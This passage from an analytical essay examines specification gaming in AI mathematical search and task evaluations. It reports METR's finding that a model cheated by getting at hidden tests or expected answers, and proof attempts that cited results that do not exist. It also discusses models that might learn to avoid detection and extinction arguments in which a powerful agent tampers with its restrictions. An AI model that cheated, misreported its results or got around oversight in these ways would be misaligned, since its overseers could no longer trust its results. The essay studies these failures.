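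The proofs in these cases were sound, and they were useful because they exposed the faults in the statements. But people had to read the statements to notice the faults. Tsoukalas and colleagues had experts do this after every Erdős proof.

A language model wrote the formal statements of the OEIS conjectures, so the team required the system to prove, before attempting a conjecture, that the formal definition gives the right first few terms of the sequence. This catches many mistakes but not all. For example, if straight lines join every pair of n points on a circle, and no three lines meet at one point inside, they divide the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for n = 1 to 5, but 31 for n = 6. A wrong definition that doubled each time would pass a test of the first five terms. *OEIS Open* (2026), a follow-up on the same conjectures, notes that integer sequences carry a relatively low risk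 of wrong statements because they mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations, while other fields depend on long chains of library definitions.

### Which accepted proof

When the statement to be proved correctly expresses the question, it hardly matters which proof the search returns, because any valid proof answers the question. For a tiling agent, the choice among accepted plans does matter, so proof search is a good way to test specifications but a poor way to test how a searcher chooses among the options its checker accepts.

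Proof search comes closer to extremal Goodhart when the system must also supply an object. In one problem from optimization theory, Tsoukalas and colleagues left an algorithm's learning schedule blank and asked the system for a schedule and a proof that the error after t steps is at most some constant times 1/t. The system found a new schedule that met this requirement. Any constant was allowed, so a schedule whose error was a million times larger at every step would also have passed. The researchers got the rate they wanted, but the proof requirement did not determine which schedule the system found.

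Another of its solutions is extreme but legitimate. Erdős problem 12(i) asks for an infinite set of whole numbers in which no member divides the sum of two larger ones. The set must also be fairly dense, with at least a fixed multiple of √N members up to N once N is large. The smallest member of the set that the system built has more than 3,800 digits. Nobody would find this set by checking small examples, but the question concerns only large N, so the answer is complete.

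The system also shows what a less strict checker might have let through. A proof either passes or fails, which gives a search little guidance, so the strongest version used language models to rank unfinished proofs by promise. When the team examined the top-ranked attempts on a sample of unsolved problems, many had moved the whole difficulty into a single unproved step that restated the theorem in slightly different words. Others relied on "established results" that did not exist. The rankers had instructions to mark down unproved steps that hide the main idea, but the rankings were relative, so these attempts may only have ranked above worse ones. Lean accepted none of them, and the result was wasted search.

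### Misread questions

A larger set of counts comes from a study without a proof checker. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Aletheia, another Google DeepMind research agent, on the 700 Erdős problems that the catalogue listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and a verifier that also works in ordinary language judged 212 of its answers potentially correct. Human mathematicians then graded them. They set aside 12 as ambiguous and reached a verdict on the other 200:

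| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not for the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

The checker failed on the 137 flawed answers, all of which a sound proof checker would have rejected. A sound checker would still have accepted the 50, which make up 79% of the technically correct answers.

Most of the 50 came from ambiguous terms. The catalogue's website sets out its conventions, but Aletheia had not been given them, so it often picked a different and equally valid meaning, such as the wrong one of two operations that mathematicians call "convolution". Other cases came from transcription errors or omissions on the website or in Erdős's own papers. The resulting question often had a trivial answer, but not always.

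The fault in Erdős problem 75, which asks for a certain infinite graph, came from one of Erdős's own papers. The paper left out the intended limit on how many points the graph may have, although Erdős had stated the problem correctly elsewhere, and the website copied the faulty version accurately. Aletheia's answer to that version was correct and not trivial, so nothing about it looked suspicious. The team learned of the fault only when it consulted outside experts. A similar fault in an earlier case, problem 124, had been easier to spot because the answer was so simple.

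Of the 13 answers to the intended question, 9 were already in the published literature. Feng and colleagues argue that formal verification cannot help with misread questions or missed literature. That is true of a proof checker alone, but writing a question in Lean forces someone to choose a definition before the search begins. This may partly explain why a smaller share of AlphaProof Nexus's Erdős proofs were of wrong statements. The two studies used different systems and different selections of problems, so the comparison is only suggestive.

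### Why solved problems are often misstated ones

Faulty statements pile up among the solved problems because many of them are easier than the real ones. Suppose 70 of 700 questions are misstated, and a system solves 70% of those but only 2% of the others. It then solves about 49 misstated questions and 13 well-stated ones, so 79% of its solutions answer the wrong question, although only 10% of the questions were wrong. (These rates are invented to match Aletheia's counts. Nobody has measured the real ones.)

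By the same arithmetic, a stronger search can reduce the share of bad results, as long as the list of questions is fixed and the searcher only looks for proofs. If a better system solved all 70 misstated questions and 20% of the others, it would solve 70 and 126, and the misstated ones would make up 36% of its solutions. If it solved everything, they would make up 10%. This reduction does not carry over to a proposer with aims of its own.

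### Numerical checkers

In another kind of search, the checker is a short program that measures an object. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems, most of which involve constructing an object with a good numerical score. A language model rewrites programs, an evaluator runs and scores each one, and the next round starts from the better programs. In the standard mode, each program is itself a search method that has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best object it can. The system matched the best known results in most cases and improved on several.

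Beating a known record is a threshold criterion, with c set at the record. The user normally writes the evaluator, and Georgiev and colleagues conclude that the choice of verifier is critical to the system's performance.

Suppose the task is to pack equal circles into a square, and the checker allows overlaps of up to 0.001 for rounding error. A searcher can then add 0.0005 to the radius of any valid packing and still pass. If the largest possible radius is 0.1, many valid packings meet a threshold of 0.099, but a packing can meet a threshold of 0.1002 only by using the tolerance. Valid solutions become rarer as the threshold approaches the true optimum, and above it every accepted solution exploits the checker.

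One defence is to let the proposer submit less. In an example from *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, the evolving program proposes only the centres of the circles. The checker rejects malformed output and works out the radius itself, so the program can't be scored on a radius that its centres don't support. The checker may also subtract a small penalty for numerical instability. The mathematician still has to design a score that reflects the intended mathematics.

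An evaluator can accept a wrong answer even when its arithmetic is exact. In one mode, AlphaEvolve writes a program that should solve a problem for every size n, and the evaluator tests it on a range of values. A construction that works on every tested value but fails beyond them would pass. This would be a fault in the specification, since the checker would have worked as specified. For one problem, about sets in finite fields, Georgiev and colleagues closed this gap by passing AlphaEvolve's general construction to a second AI system, which proved it correct, and then to a third, which wrote the proof in Lean.

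### Task evaluations

Unintended successes can have a very large effect on a headline number. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates their "time horizons". A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks.

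METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the evaluation environment or uses a strategy that the task rules out. In some runs the model obtained information about hidden tests or about the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had evaluated with the same standard set-up. The estimate depends almost entirely on what happens to these runs:

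| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and both come from the same runs. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so the middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

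METR does not regard any of the three numbers as robust. The lowest, 11.3 hours, could be too low because the model might have been able to solve honestly some of the tasks it cheated on, or too high because any cheating METR missed still counts as success. METR also thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can change how often a model cheats. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, so 270 hours is very unlikely to describe its real ability.

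### Sorting the cases

| Case | Sort | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Aletheia: flawed proofs that passed its own verifier | flaw in the checker | 137 of 200 |
| Aletheia: correct answers to unintended questions | faulty specification | 50 of 200 |
| AlphaProof Nexus: Erdős 125 and 741(i), Green 57 | faulty specification | 3 named cases |
| AlphaProof Nexus: Erdős 12(i), learning schedule | legitimate, the first of them extreme | 2 named cases |
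| GPT-5.6 Sol: cheating runs | mostly flaw in the checker | highest rate METR had detected |

METR's cases are the hardest to classify. If the formal criterion is "solve the task within its rules", a run that got hold of the answer did not meet it, and the automatic scoring is flawed. If the criterion is "pass the hidden tests", the run did meet it, and the criterion itself was faulty. The table uses the first reading because the rules are part of METR's tasks. For a designer who proves statements about a test score, the second reading would apply, and the same behaviour would support the threshold argument.

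The faulty specifications support that argument most directly. In each of them, a result met the formal criterion but missed the intention, even though the searcher had no apparent purpose beyond finding an answer. The extreme solution to Erdős 12(i) shows that an unusual result can be free of errors. The worst case for a threshold is a proposer that picks a harmful option from the accepted set to serve some other goal, and none of these cases involves one.

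### What these records leave out

None of these studies varied search strength and counted how often an accepted result missed the intention. Tsoukalas and colleagues compared weaker and stronger versions of their system, but only on the nine Erdős problems whose statements they had already validated. A simple version solved all nine, at a higher cost on the hardest, and versions with smaller language models solved none. Georgiev and colleagues compared between 2 and 20 parallel threads, and cheap and expensive language models, on a problem with a clean and fast evaluator. They measured how quickly and at what cost each setup reached a good result. Neither comparison could show whether stronger search widens the gap between formal and intended value.

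Experts checked the statements of the Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus solved, but these checks don't give an error rate for the 344 problems it didn't solve. Without that rate, we can't tell how strongly success selects for faulty statements.

The record includes only the failures that people notice. At one stage Feng and colleagues counted 9 new solutions by Aletheia. The count fell to 4 as they searched the literature and showed the results to more experts, and they warn that even 4 is an upper bound on the number of new solutions. Larger searches make this checking harder to complete. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems, about half of them unverified at release, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). The data sources also differ. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) contrasts First Proof, a fixed set of problems with published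 referee reports, with the community wiki on AI and the Erdős problems, an observational record of many kinds of activity.

A low count of failures would be hard to interpret for the same reason. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and shared incidents. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

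### Hypotheses that nobody can safely test

Some questions about very strong search can't be settled by observation because the experiments might be too dangerous to run. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) discusses the hypothesis that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. The paper calls this Extinction-level Goodhart's Law and takes no position on whether it is true. People should not test it by experiment unless they are already confident that it is false. Gathering less direct evidence usually also requires building powerful AI, which adds to the risk if the risk is real.

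That leaves theory, and Kovarik and colleagues ask what a model would need to contain in order to examine the usual argument for the hypothesis. The argument runs as follows:

1. People cannot specify their values perfectly.
2. A badly specified goal gives an agent reasons to disrupt its environment, because almost anything can serve as a resource.
3. Enough disruption would kill everyone, since people depend on that environment.
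4. Restrictions fail against a powerful enough agent. It could work through other people, build helpers, tamper with the restrictions, or do something that nobody foresaw.

A model that leaves out one of these steps cannot test it. If an agent's only actions are labelled "help" and "harm", for example, the model has assumed away the difficulty of specifying values. They compare this to using a model with a stationary Moon to settle whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. An informative model also needs an environment that the agent can take apart, outcomes that stand for extinction, and at least one way around restrictions. It should aim seriously for accuracy, yet be simple enough for experts to find strategies and prove that they are near-optimal. Each requirement seems to make the model more complex, so a model that meets them all may be too complex to analyse. They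 conclude that extinction caused by AI might be invisible to existing scientific methods, whether or not the danger is real.

They also suggest that smaller parts of the problem could be studied separately. Proof search is a good way to study the first step, because even careful mathematicians wrote down questions that differed from what they meant. It doesn't help with the second or third, since a wrong theorem in Lean disrupts nothing. METR's evaluation is slightly relevant to the fourth, because the model could reach some information that was meant to be hidden.

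The second step is the doubtful one for a threshold criterion, since an agent that needs only 20 logged parcels has little reason to dismantle anything. If an unverified proposer has its own goal, the hypothesis would apply to that goal, and the threshold would be one of the restrictions on pursuing it. Kovarik and colleagues limit the claim to arbitrarily powerful optimization, which may not be achievable, and do not estimate how much optimization would be enough.
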